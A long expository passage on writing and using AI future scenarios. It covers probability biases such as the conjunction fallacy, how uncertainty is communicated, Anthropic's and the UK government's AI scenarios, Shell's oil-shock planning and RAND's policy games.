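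A fall in prices would not show that investors believed the story, either. A trader who thinks it is nonsense may still sell if she expects others to panic. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which accused the story's writers of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

The story covered the spiral of falling spending and further layoffs that Anthropic's economists had to leave out of their model. Fiction can include a danger before anyone has worked out how to model it. But a writer who names companies should assume that some people will act on what the story says about them, however it is labelled.

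### Why detail makes a story seem likely

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second answer. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

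Critics have argued that many people read the first answer as "a bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their choice sensible. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is harder to explain away. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters and analysts at a conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

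The longer version was more than three times as convincing, although it required two events instead of one. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which they found hard to imagine without one. Since each group saw only one version, nobody contradicted themselves. The public also usually sees scenarios one at a time, with nothing to compare them with.

Citrini's plot happens to have five steps, which makes it useful for working out what detail costs. Suppose a reader thinks each step is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is then

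0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33 per cent.

The reader has agreed with every step and may well finish the story thinking it will probably happen, but by her own estimates it probably won't. For the whole chain to be 80 per cent likely, each step would have to be about 96 per cent likely.

Marcus uses the same kind of arithmetic against AI 2027. He supposes that the race ending needs eight developments, gives each a 5 per cent chance, treats them as independent, and gets about four in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, the same eight steps give 17 per cent. The steps are also not independent, because AI that speeds up research would make the later breakthroughs more likely. And the calculation covers only one route to disaster, when there might be many others. A detailed enough account of the past five years would have seemed almost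 impossible beforehand. Marcus has a stronger case when he complains that the story gives readers no sense of how uncertain each step is.

A writer who picks the most likely event at every step will tend to produce a future with too few interruptions. In reply to a reader who had written a slower version of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project supposed that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30 per cent chance of happening. A story made up of the most likely events would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

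### Several stories can mislead as well

Telling more than one story may not solve the problem. In a study described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely various futures were for countries such as Canada, which at the time might have lost Quebec. He also had them work through scenarios of how those futures could come about. Each scenario made its own outcome seem more likely, but the specialists did not lower their other estimates to match, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100 per cent. The most flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most susceptible, apparently because they could see the sense in every story.

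Imagining a future can affect behaviour too. In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported an experiment on householders in Arizona. Some heard about the benefits of cable television, while others were asked to imagine enjoying the same benefits at home. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. Cable television is very different from AGI, but the result suggests that a scenario about "you and your job" can influence what readers do as well as inform them.

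Several scenarios are better than one for most purposes, because they stop readers from fixing on a single future. Writers can limit readers' tendency to overestimate the scenarios' combined probability by asking them to divide 100 points between the scenarios and "something else". A reader who wants to give 60 points to each of three scenarios will then see that the total is 180.

### The case for detail

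The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the group's own work of how detail exposes mistakes. The group wanted a scenario in which the United States and China agreed on a pause before AI could automate coding. When they tried to write the scene, they realised that neither side could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. A sentence such as "the two countries should agree to pause" would have hidden this gap. They then added a crash programme to develop the technology.

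The paper also admits that detail has drawbacks. Writing "with 38 per cent probability" in the middle of a story is awkward, and critics may focus on details that don't matter. Writers can become more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped. They may also overestimate the chance of the future they have described, because people tend to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

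The arguments for and against detailed scenarios are mostly about different people. Detail helps writers because they have to make the pieces fit and notice when they don't. Readers see only the finished story, without the failed attempts, and are more likely to be persuaded than to find a fault. They have to do some of the work themselves to get the same benefit.

The AI Futures Project offered $100 for finding an error in its scenario, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed it, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. Alexander hoped people would find the story concrete enough to reject and would then write their own. Lunt quotes him in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, rejects the story and writes another. Hardly anyone would have replied to a vague statement that AI will be important. But such replies come from people who already follow the subject, and the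 wider public mostly sees the original.

### What readers do without probabilities

Climate science offers a long-running example of what happens when scenarios come without odds. In 2011, researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases without saying how likely any of them was. The pathways had plain labels, such as RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, in which the number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. RCP8.5, the highest, described a world with a growing population, slow technological progress and no climate policy. It lay near the top of the range of published no-policy scenarios.

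Scientists, officials and journalists widely presented the emissions pathway RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if nothing changed. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that the pathway required coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. It led to nearly 5°C of warming, while the policies then in force were expected to lead to about 3°C. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues (2020) replied, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, that the pathway had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and was still useful for planning up to mid-century.

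Both arguments can be right, since a pathway may fit the first 15 years well and the last 50 badly. The mistake was in the label. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four without a target for limiting emissions, so readers naturally took it for the default, and its neutral name didn't prevent this. The UK's AI scenarios could be misread in the same way, since a hurried reader could easily take one of the harsher ones for a forecast of what will happen if ministers do nothing.

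### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Writers sometimes leave out odds and ranges because they fear that people will stop listening. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, some with a numerical range and some with only a verbal warning that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty in both cases. The range reduced trust in the figure only slightly and had little effect on trust in its source, while the verbal warning reduced trust more.

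These were statistics about the present with fairly narrow ranges, and readers might react quite differently to a range that runs from 2029 to "never". In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate change scientists' predictions*, Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) studied something closer to a scenario, scientists' predictions of sea-level rise. Americans trusted the scientists more when they gave a best and a worst case along with the most likely figure. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storms made the full extent of the damage impossible to know. People seem to accept uncertainty more easily when somebody can put limits on it, which is often the hardest part of predicting the future of AI.

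False certainty also does harm later, when conflicting evidence appears. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) gave British adults an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, worded either with certainty or with an admission of doubt, and then showed them conflicting evidence. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell less among those whose announcement had admitted doubt. AI scenarios will probably need frequent correction, which is a strong reason to admit uncertainty from the start.

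Numbers usually convey likelihood more clearly than words. In 1951, American intelligence officers agreed to write of a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out*, a briefing for chief executives, also describes likelihood in words. It calls continued rapid progress the writer's "dominant assumption", tells readers to expect a catastrophe within 18 months, and describes slower, messier progress as "very plausible" and, for some people, the most likely outcome. Each scenario takes only a paragraph or two and comes with practical advice, which suits a busy reader. But a chief executive could not tell from the briefing whether to spend more on preparing for the catastrophe or for slow progress.

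Scenarios are hard to attach odds to because the chance that any detailed story comes true exactly is close to zero. A percentage has to refer to a broader group of futures, which the writer has to define. The Government Office for Science describes its five scenarios as not mutually exclusive, so their percentages would not need to add up to 100.

Odds are often easier to give for a question that matters to the reader, such as whether AI will be able to do most remote office work by 2030. The writer can then say whose estimate it is and print a dissenting one beside it. If nobody will give a number, the first page should at least explain why the writer chose the scenario. "We picked this because it would be very hard to cope with, not because we expect it" is enough to keep readers from mistaking the scenario for a forecast, as happened with the climate scenario RCP8.5.

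### Asking readers what they expect

Anthropic's website on the economic future starts with a nurse and the tasks that make up her job, then describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. Readers then give their own expectations by answering five questions about the main inputs to the economic model, such as how much people will use AI and how long someone who loses a job will take to find another. The model turns their answers into figures for 2030, and readers can compare their predictions with other people's.

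This has an advantage over a story. Someone who thinks firms will be slow to adopt AI can change that one answer and see what difference it makes, instead of dismissing the whole scenario. She can also find out that she and a colleague disagree only about adoption.

The site still steers its readers in some ways. The nurse is a reassuring choice, because AI takes over her charts and she gains time for her patients. Further down, Anthropic mentions call-centre workers who may have to find a different occupation. An introduction about one of them would have been just as accurate but left a very different impression. Visitors also see the company's three scenarios before they enter their own views, and the scenarios probably influence some answers. They come without probabilities, but "extreme" sounds unlikely, and the middle scenario tends to look like the sensible choice.

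To find out what the public expects, Korinek and colleagues put the five questions to 10,980 American adults in August 2026. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment of 4.6 per cent and GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. The website gives rounder figures of about 5 per cent for unemployment and 10 per cent for GDP. About one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario.

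The model produced those figures for GDP and unemployment. The survey didn't ask respondents to predict either, although the broadcaster Michigan Public reported that the average respondent "projects" a significant boost in economic growth. Some of the agreement with the substantial scenario is also built in, because the researchers used that scenario's settings for everything the survey didn't cover, such as how quickly pay adjusts and how many new tasks appear.

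Turning the answers into inputs also takes a good deal of judgement. The researchers listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. They treated the eight together as 95 per cent of knowledge work. The median respondent expected AI to manage six by 2030. Since knowledge workers hold about 62 per cent of jobs, this becomes 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62, or about 44 per cent of all work. The rule is reasonable, but a respondent who ticked "a working software product" would probably be surprised by how large a share of the economy that answer was taken to represent.

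The results for GDP and unemployment come only from the 3,259 people, about 30 per cent of the sample, who answered all five questions. "Not sure" did not count as an answer, so the headline result leaves out most of the people who were unsure, the group a public explanation most needs to reach.

The median also doesn't show how divided people are. For example, 39 per cent expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40 per cent thought it never would. Roughly 30 per cent expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49 per cent expected it to at least halve the time. Few people may hold the median view, so a writer would do better to answer the doubts of both groups than to address a "typical" respondent.

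### Dates and familiar comparisons

A date makes a scenario easier to connect with ordinary life, because a parent can work out how old her children will be. But a date may change minds less than writers hope. In an experiment published in the *Journal of Politics*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some read that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060, while a comparison group saw no date. The nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about automation, but barely changed their estimates of when jobs would be lost or their support for responses such as retraining and a basic income.

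The passages were short, so a long and vivid story might have a larger effect. Still, the experiment is a reason not to choose an early date to alarm people, because the writer would risk credibility for very little gain.

Comparisons with older technology are another common way to convey scale. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* compares Anthropic's modest scenario to the arrival of the internet, and the substantial one to the internet and electricity arriving at once, and describes the extreme one as unprecedented. These descriptions are much easier to remember than 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 per cent of GDP.

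But a comparison also reminds readers of everything else they know about the older technology. Most people would say the internet changed their lives enormously, and may not realise that here it stands for a small economic effect. Electricity took decades to change factories, while the substantial scenario covers three and a half years, so the comparison conveys the size of the change fairly well but not its speed. Most people also think of electricity as a blessing, and may not connect it with office workers losing their jobs. One extra sentence can deal with both problems with the electricity comparison, for example: "The gains would be on the scale of electricity, but they would come in a few years, and many office workers would lose out."

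Growth rates need similar explanation. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by about 15 per cent a year. Michigan Public described this as more than seven times the current pace, and Anthropic's website adds that the economy would double every four and a half years. Both are correct, but the doubling time is probably more useful, because readers can compare it with the length of a mortgage or a child's time at school.

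### Rewriting one sentence

AI 2027 gives a good example of how to explain a technical measure. Its "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI's help as it would in a week and a half without it. AI 2027 also explains that the multiplier covers better methods but not growth in computing power, which it estimates accounts for about half of AI's progress.

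The same approach works for METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. A technical report in the spring of 2026 might have contained this sentence:

"The model has an 80 per cent time horizon of approximately three hours on software tasks."

Most people would take this to mean that the AI can work for three hours, or that it is right 80 per cent of the time. In fact, the three hours are a skilled person's time, and the AI may need only minutes. A version for a general reader could be:

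"If you give this AI ten programming jobs that would each take a skilled person about three hours, it will probably finish eight of them properly, and someone will still have to find out which two went wrong."

The rewritten version is more than twice as long. It replaces the percentage with a count, which people tend to handle better. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about percentages of men in a health survey, 65 per cent of respondents committed the conjunction fallacy, but only 25 per cent did when asked how many men out of 100. The rewrite ends with what an employer would need to know. If a project consists of five such jobs in a row, nobody checks the work, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five go well is again only 33 per cent.

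## How scenarios become a shared language inside an organisation

People who work together can get more lasting use from a scenario than someone who reads it alone, because they can refer back to it in a few words. Suppose a finance official is forecasting income tax and an education official is planning courses for adults. The first assumes that AI will mostly help office workers, who will go on earning and paying tax. The second assumes that AI will replace many of them and that they will need retraining. Each plan looks sensible on its own, and the two officials could exchange drafts for months without noticing the contradiction.

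If two officials know the UK's AI 2030 scenarios, one can ask the other, "Is your tax forecast set in Augmented Growth or in Transformation Economy?" Each name stands for a set of assumptions about who controls AI, how firms use it and what happens to the people they no longer need. The officials can then see that they have assumed different futures, and perhaps run the forecast again in the other scenario, without having to agree on which is more likely.

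A scenario's name works as shorthand only if the people using it have the same future in mind. An official who has heard of Slow Burn but never read it might think that little changes in that scenario, when in fact AI writes nearly all software. Two people who use one name for different futures believe they agree, so they are worse off than two who have to spell out their assumptions.

### Shell's first attempts

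The best-known attempt to build such a language took place at the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack describes it from the inside in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). Wack, an economist, spent 1971 to 1981 running the part of Shell's planning department that studied the business environment.

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that the future would resemble the past. Longer-range studies then suggested that buyers would soon be competing for oil, which had long been plentiful, and that Shell could not go on expanding as before. Planners in France tried scenarios by crossing two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market. The four resulting scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

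A set for the whole company followed in 1971. One scenario continued existing trends. In the others, producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel, the world economy grew slowly, or coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market. Wack thought the set was consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use it. They were used to uncertainty and regularly bet millions of dollars on wells that might be dry, but for a well they could reason from geological theory and similar rock formations. The scenarios gave them no basis for judging the uncertainties they described.

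The planners therefore worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves, but if it pumped as much as the oil companies expected, it would earn more than it could usefully spend. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so higher prices would suit it better than higher output. No exporter had both large reserves and a great need for income. The planners concluded that producers would have good reasons to limit supply and would do so, and that much of what had looked uncertain was already settled.

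### What managers heard before the oil shock

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two groups. In the first group, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. These scenarios differed in whether companies, governments or nobody found a solution. In the second group there was somehow enough oil. The team included these scenarios mainly to show managers how much they had to assume to be optimistic.

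The planners called one of the optimistic scenarios "three miracles". The first miracle was finding enough new oil in every producing region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent in each region. Even with only three regions and independent odds, the chance of success in all of them would have been 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent. The second miracle was that producers would happily use up their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that no war, accident or surge in demand would occur while there was no spare capacity to deal with it.

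The presentation impressed Shell's top managers, who extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger national companies and decided to warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The next level of management attended unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them. Over the following months, though, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack later thought that six scenarios were far too many, and that they needed names that conveyed what drove each one.

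In the simpler 1973 version, Shell was in a canoe on a calm river, with white water around the bend and an unfamiliar landscape beyond it. The planners dropped the scenarios with plentiful oil and explained to each part of the company what "the rapids" would mean for it. They told exploration and production managers that they would soon lose most of their concessions, and refining and marketing managers that they would soon work in a low-growth industry. Low growth mattered because Shell had always been able to build too many refineries and wait a year or two for demand to catch up. Since the shock would affect every country differently, national companies would also have to make more decisions for themselves.

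Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption, one by five years and the other by 15. Wack did not believe in them, but they let managers estimate how much they would regret preparing too early.

The Arab oil embargo came in October 1973, about two years before the date in the 1972 scenarios. Wack admits that events persuaded the managers his presentations had failed to convince. By then, he writes, Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what "the rapids" meant, and each could respond to local conditions without waiting for instructions from head office.

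The language that spread through Shell described a single future. By 1973 Wack was certain the disruption would come, and left open only its timing, size and how people would respond. This was closer to a forecast, with scenarios for the consequences, than to a set of equally plausible futures, and it served Shell well because the forecast was right. Planners working on AI could copy the vivid image and the tailored messages, but they have few premises as well established as the size of Saudi Arabia's reserves.

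### Planning as learning

In 1985 Shell's planners brought the company's top managers together for an exercise to prepare for another disruption, this time cheap oil, according to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*. Arie de Geus, who headed group planning at Shell, described the exercise in *Planning as Learning* (1988). Oil cost about $28 a barrel, and few managers wanted to discuss a price of $15. The planners asked them to suppose that it was April 1986 and the price had fallen to $16, and then asked what their government, their competitors and they themselves would do. The actual price was still $27 in early January 1986, but it fell to $17 by the beginning of February and was $10 in April.

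De Geus argued that planning is useful when it changes managers' shared picture of the business, because managers, not planners, make the decisions. On this view, an exercise in which managers have to answer questions is more useful than a document they agree with.

Kees van der Heijden, another former Shell planner, called an organisation's continuing discussion of its strategy the "strategic conversation". He included remarks over lunch and in corridors as well as formal meetings. A scenario has entered the conversation when managers bring it up without a planner in the room. WikiEducator's *A brief history* quotes him as saying that forecasting "produces answers", while scenario planning "had made people ask the crucial questions".

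### How much credit the scenarios deserve

Shell is often said to have risen from seventh to second place among the big oil companies, partly because of its scenarios. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the claim but notes that scholars dispute the cause. No one can know how Shell would have done in the 1970s without scenarios. By Wack's own account, it was already less centralised than its rivals, which would have helped it adapt anyway.

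The scenarios did not prevent expensive mistakes either. The business magazine strategy+business cites failed investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and the 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform, which caused a public outcry. It adds that most companies struggle to turn scenarios into decisions. The historian Jenny Andersson is sceptical of the legend for another reason. In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), she treats the scenarios partly as a way for Shell to influence how others saw the future of energy. Shell's briefings to governments before the shock fit that reading, but they also fit a sincere wish to warn them.

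Most of the detailed evidence comes from Wack and his colleagues, who had good reason to remember the work favourably. But Wack's figure of a third is more believable because it makes his work look less successful. It seems fairly safe to conclude that many Shell managers had thought about an oil shock before it happened and had words for discussing it. The amount of money this made for Shell is unknown.

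### Few scenarios, good names and regular use

People can only use scenarios as shorthand if they can remember them. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), Wack advised never presenting more than four, and ideally three. In his second article of 1985, Wack recalled hearing a well-known futurist present a set of six. He found it beautifully written but "impenetrable" for the managers who would have to use it.

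When three scenarios differ only in degree, managers tend to choose the middle one or split the difference. Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios carry this risk. Scenarios named for different kinds of future, such as Open Frontier and Transformation Economy, are harder to average.

A good name also helps people recall the story. OECD OPSI's *Instant Scenarios* describes how two OECD officials used a language model to write scenarios for their own strategy meetings. They asked it to give each one a catchy name. They recommend the method only for informal discussion among colleagues who know the stories are fiction. Scenarios written this quickly may be good enough to start a conversation, but colleagues who had no part in making them have less reason to keep using the names.

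*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes work at Unum Limited, a British insurer. Unum covers more than 2.8 million people through their employers, so it has an interest in how many people will have jobs. In early 2025 its strategy team used executives' survey answers and interviews to identify the company's "ghost scenario", the future that its existing strategy assumed but nobody had written down. In that scenario, present trends continued and AI disrupted employment only moderately.

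The team then held a one-day workshop for staff from sales, operations, marketing and technology. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it causes widespread job losses, and worked out how events could lead to each outcome by 2040. The final four scenarios, the ghost scenario and three alternatives, varied in how AI affected the demand for workers and how far the government intervened. The team used AI to make a three-minute video about life in each future, and reported that the videos helped executives reach a shared understanding faster than text did.

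Writing down the ghost scenario, the future an organisation assumes by default, was probably the most useful step. Every organisation has one, and if it has no name, people treat it as reality and the alternatives as speculation. Naming it and including it with the other scenarios lets people question its assumptions.

The food company Fazer also started by identifying 15 of its managers' assumptions. Its scenarios were mainly about crops and climate, but its experience applies to AI too. In the annual strategy review, each of its businesses had to set out the main issues it would face in every scenario. Fazer learned that people too easily set aside scenarios that aren't part of an existing process. After two years, staff will be more familiar with a scenario that appears in every budget template than with one that had a big launch.

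These accounts are encouraging, but one of the article's four authors works for Unum, another works for Fazer, and the other two run scenario programmes at Oxford. Ramirez and colleagues report that the scenarios clarified Unum's choices, but they do not say which choice the company changed.

There is even less public evidence about AI laboratories. Anthropic publishes economic scenarios, and *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by two economists at Google DeepMind, assesses 11 economic policies partly by how well they would last across different scenarios. Both are mainly about what society should prepare for. Laboratories may well use scenarios to plan their own hiring, security or product releases, but there is no public account of this comparable with Wack's.

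### A common baseline for British departments

The UK government wants its AI scenarios to do for departments roughly what "the rapids" did for Shell's national companies. In the foreword to the 2026 set, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, says she hopes the scenarios will become a "shared baseline" for thinking about AI across government and make long-term plans more consistent. The Government Office for Science reports that the first set was widely used and that departments regularly ask for it. The office also offers briefings, workshops and guidance to help departments apply the new set.

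Thirteen departments and other public bodies took part in the workshops for the update, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. Officials are more likely to use scenarios that their own colleagues worked on, so this should help. The Department for Work and Pensions is not listed among the participants, although it would pay benefits to people who lost their jobs in the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It may have contributed in some other way, but a common language for job losses would be of limited use if the department did not share it.

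The scenarios are deliberately broad, so each department has to work out what they mean for its own field. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the questions that teams should discuss, starting with how they would meet their objectives in a given scenario and what would become easier or harder.

The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the scenarios most among the documented cases. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and asked how the health service would use it, govern it and benefit from it. It then redefined four of the other uncertainties for health. "Access", for example, came to mean whether the system had the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and "global cooperation" covered whether Britain would build its own AI or buy it from abroad.

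The department kept three of the five scenarios (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each one further into the future under more extreme conditions. It examined what each would mean for the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people in the AI sector and officials to find out whether the results were believable and complete. The team coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used them to revise the scenarios.

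Asking the same questions of every scenario makes the answers easy to compare, and the interviews brought in people who know how hospitals work. The choice of scenarios is more doubtful. All three have high adoption, so, like the full UK set, they leave out a future in which AI is capable but little used. The department also dropped Open Frontier, in which cheap AI helps criminals attack faster than organisations can defend themselves. Hospitals have good reason to consider that future, because the WannaCry attack of 2017 forced the National Health Service to cancel thousands of appointments.

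Local versions of the scenarios can also weaken the shared language. The health department's adapted Take-Off extends further into the future and is more extreme than the Take-Off a Treasury official has read about. Officials in the two departments can still understand each other if the health department states what it changed. Otherwise, the government could end up with 13 different versions while officials assume they are all talking about the same thing.

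### Games as a faster route

A game can give a group a common experience in an afternoon. In RAND's Infinite Potential series, players usually act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as national security adviser. RAND gives them an AI crisis, and they discuss what it means, consider options prepared by imaginary staff and advise the president how to respond.

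Each session takes two hours. Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers who run the series, counted 52 sessions and more than 1,400 player hours in about a year, across nine scenarios. That works out to 13 or 14 players per session. At that rate, RAND would need nearly 40 sessions to reach 500 officials, which is a lot of work but much less than running a scenario project in every office.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026), published in November, covers the games on economic disruption. RAND ran 26 of these games between April 2025 and May 2026, with players from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios were called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Players faced profound economic disruption caused by advanced AI, while public trust in institutions and technical control of AI might also be breaking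 down. They had to identify the main problems, the capabilities governments would need and the plans that should exist beforehand.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The overall conclusion is that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has to respond.

That conclusion is partly built into the games. If the designers make jobs disappear quickly, the players will report that jobs are disappearing quickly, and running the game 26 times adds no evidence that this will happen. The games are better evidence of what experienced people look for in such a crisis and can't find. If a former official asks for weekly layoff figures during a simulated crisis and learns that nobody collects them, the players have found a real gap in the data.

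A two-hour game also leaves out things that take months, such as passing a law or losing an election. Players risk nothing by being bold. People who agree to spend an afternoon on AGI may also take the subject more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

The same limits apply to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players take the parts of government leaders and technology executives. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that a race between companies usually developed, and that firms stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. This may reveal something about competition, but it may also reflect the rules of the game or players' ideas about technology executives.

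The most useful finding for building a shared language comes from another RAND scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought was left, so people who seemed to disagree about policy were partly disagreeing about the definition and the timing. Without such an exercise, a committee would have to discover these differences during a real crisis, while also deciding what to do.

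### Do scenario exercises change judgement?

Experiments give some support to the idea that scenarios affect how people think. Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, studied the ranges that management students gave for uncertain quantities. When people are asked for a range with a 90 per cent chance of containing, say, the price of oil in ten years, they usually make it too narrow. Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after working with plausible scenarios. Extreme scenarios could have the opposite effect, perhaps because the students dismissed them and felt surer of their first opinion. Wider ranges are a good sign in overconfident people, but they don't show that anyone has become better at predicting.

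*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment, also with management students, in which scenario planning reduced framing bias. A manager shows this bias if she supports a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" but rejects the same plan when it is described as one that "loses 400 of 600 jobs".

Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked experts in freight transport planning to judge long-term investments before and after considering scenarios. The experts favoured an investment more if it did well in the scenario they had seen, and less if it did badly. Their confidence did not rise or fall consistently. After seeing several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

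The freight study is the most relevant to governments. It is encouraging that experts respond to scenarios, but worrying that how their views shift depends on which scenarios they are shown. A department that has worked through only high-adoption futures may become keener to buy AI for that reason alone. Abdelwahed and colleagues, citing the wider literature, say the evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters bias.

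All three experiments measured the judgement of individuals over a short period. They did not examine whether a common vocabulary helps a large organisation notice contradictions over several years, which is much harder to test. The best evidence on that is still the testimony of people like Wack.

### When the words mislead

A name can change behaviour even if nothing else changes. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a game in which each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other. The rules and payoffs were always the same, but about a third of the students cooperated when the game was called the "Wall Street Game", compared with about two thirds when it was called the "Community Game".

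Many names for AI scenarios suggest whether the future they describe is good or bad. RAND has named two geopolitical futures "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s". In "Cold War 2", AGI development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China, while in "The New '90s" it is centralised and strengthens the United States. An American official can tell at once which of these he is supposed to want, and the name "Cold War 2" may make a proposal to cooperate with China sound naive before anyone has explained it. *Beyond Tomorrow* (2026), a set of scenarios for 2050 from the consultancy BCG, includes "AI Abundance" and "Digital Darwinism", names that make the first future sound desirable and the second threatening.

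The UK's names are milder but can still mislead. Open Frontier sounds inviting but describes a future of frequent attacks and considerable job losses. Take-Off may sound like good news to an economist, who uses the word for the start of sustained growth. AI researchers use it for the climb beyond human-level AI, and the Centre for Future Generations has a different scenario with the same name. People in the same meeting could therefore use "take-off" to mean different things.

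Meaningless labels would avoid this problem, but Shell tried letters and numbers in 1972 and Wack regretted it. It seems better to choose a name that describes the scenario's main event and test it on people who haven't read the scenario. If most of them guess wrongly whether the scenario describes a good future to live in, the name needs changing.

A favourite scenario can also easily turn into the plan when senior people use its name much more often than the others, because their staff soon learn which future to write for. Senior support makes a vocabulary spread, so this risk grows as the vocabulary catches on. Shell's planners took the risk knowingly in 1973, and the phantom scenarios at least made managers work out what it would cost if the disruption came late. A laboratory whose leaders constantly talk about rapid takeoff could do the same by costing its plans for a five-year delay.

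People may also keep using a scenario's name after the evidence behind it is out of date. The Government Office for Science has replaced its 2023 scenarios, but the old names still appear in other people's documents, such as Unpredictable Advanced AI in a law firm's summary (Whittaker, *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*). A plan that refers only to "the AI scenarios" could mean either set. Adding the year and the assumptions that matter to the plan would prevent this confusion, as in "Slow Burn (2026): AI improves slowly after 2028, and few organisations let it work alone."

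An organisation can check with little effort whether its people share a language. It can give officials in several teams the same budget or strategy, ask each to write down which scenario it assumes and why, and compare the answers before anyone discusses them. If they choose different scenarios, the plan is unclear. If they choose the same one but give incompatible reasons, they have learned its name without agreeing on what it describes.

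## Using scenarios to choose policies and plans

Officials who understand one another's scenarios still have to choose a plan. The Government Office for Science doesn't give them probabilities for its scenarios, but they can make a lot of progress by identifying the scenarios in which each plan fails, then asking about probabilities only where the answer would change their choice.

### Stress testing, backcasting and shock testing

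The UK guidance recommends three exercises. One is a stress test, in which officials check a plan against each scenario to see where it fails. For each one, they ask which features of that future would help or hinder the plan, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to start, stop or change today.

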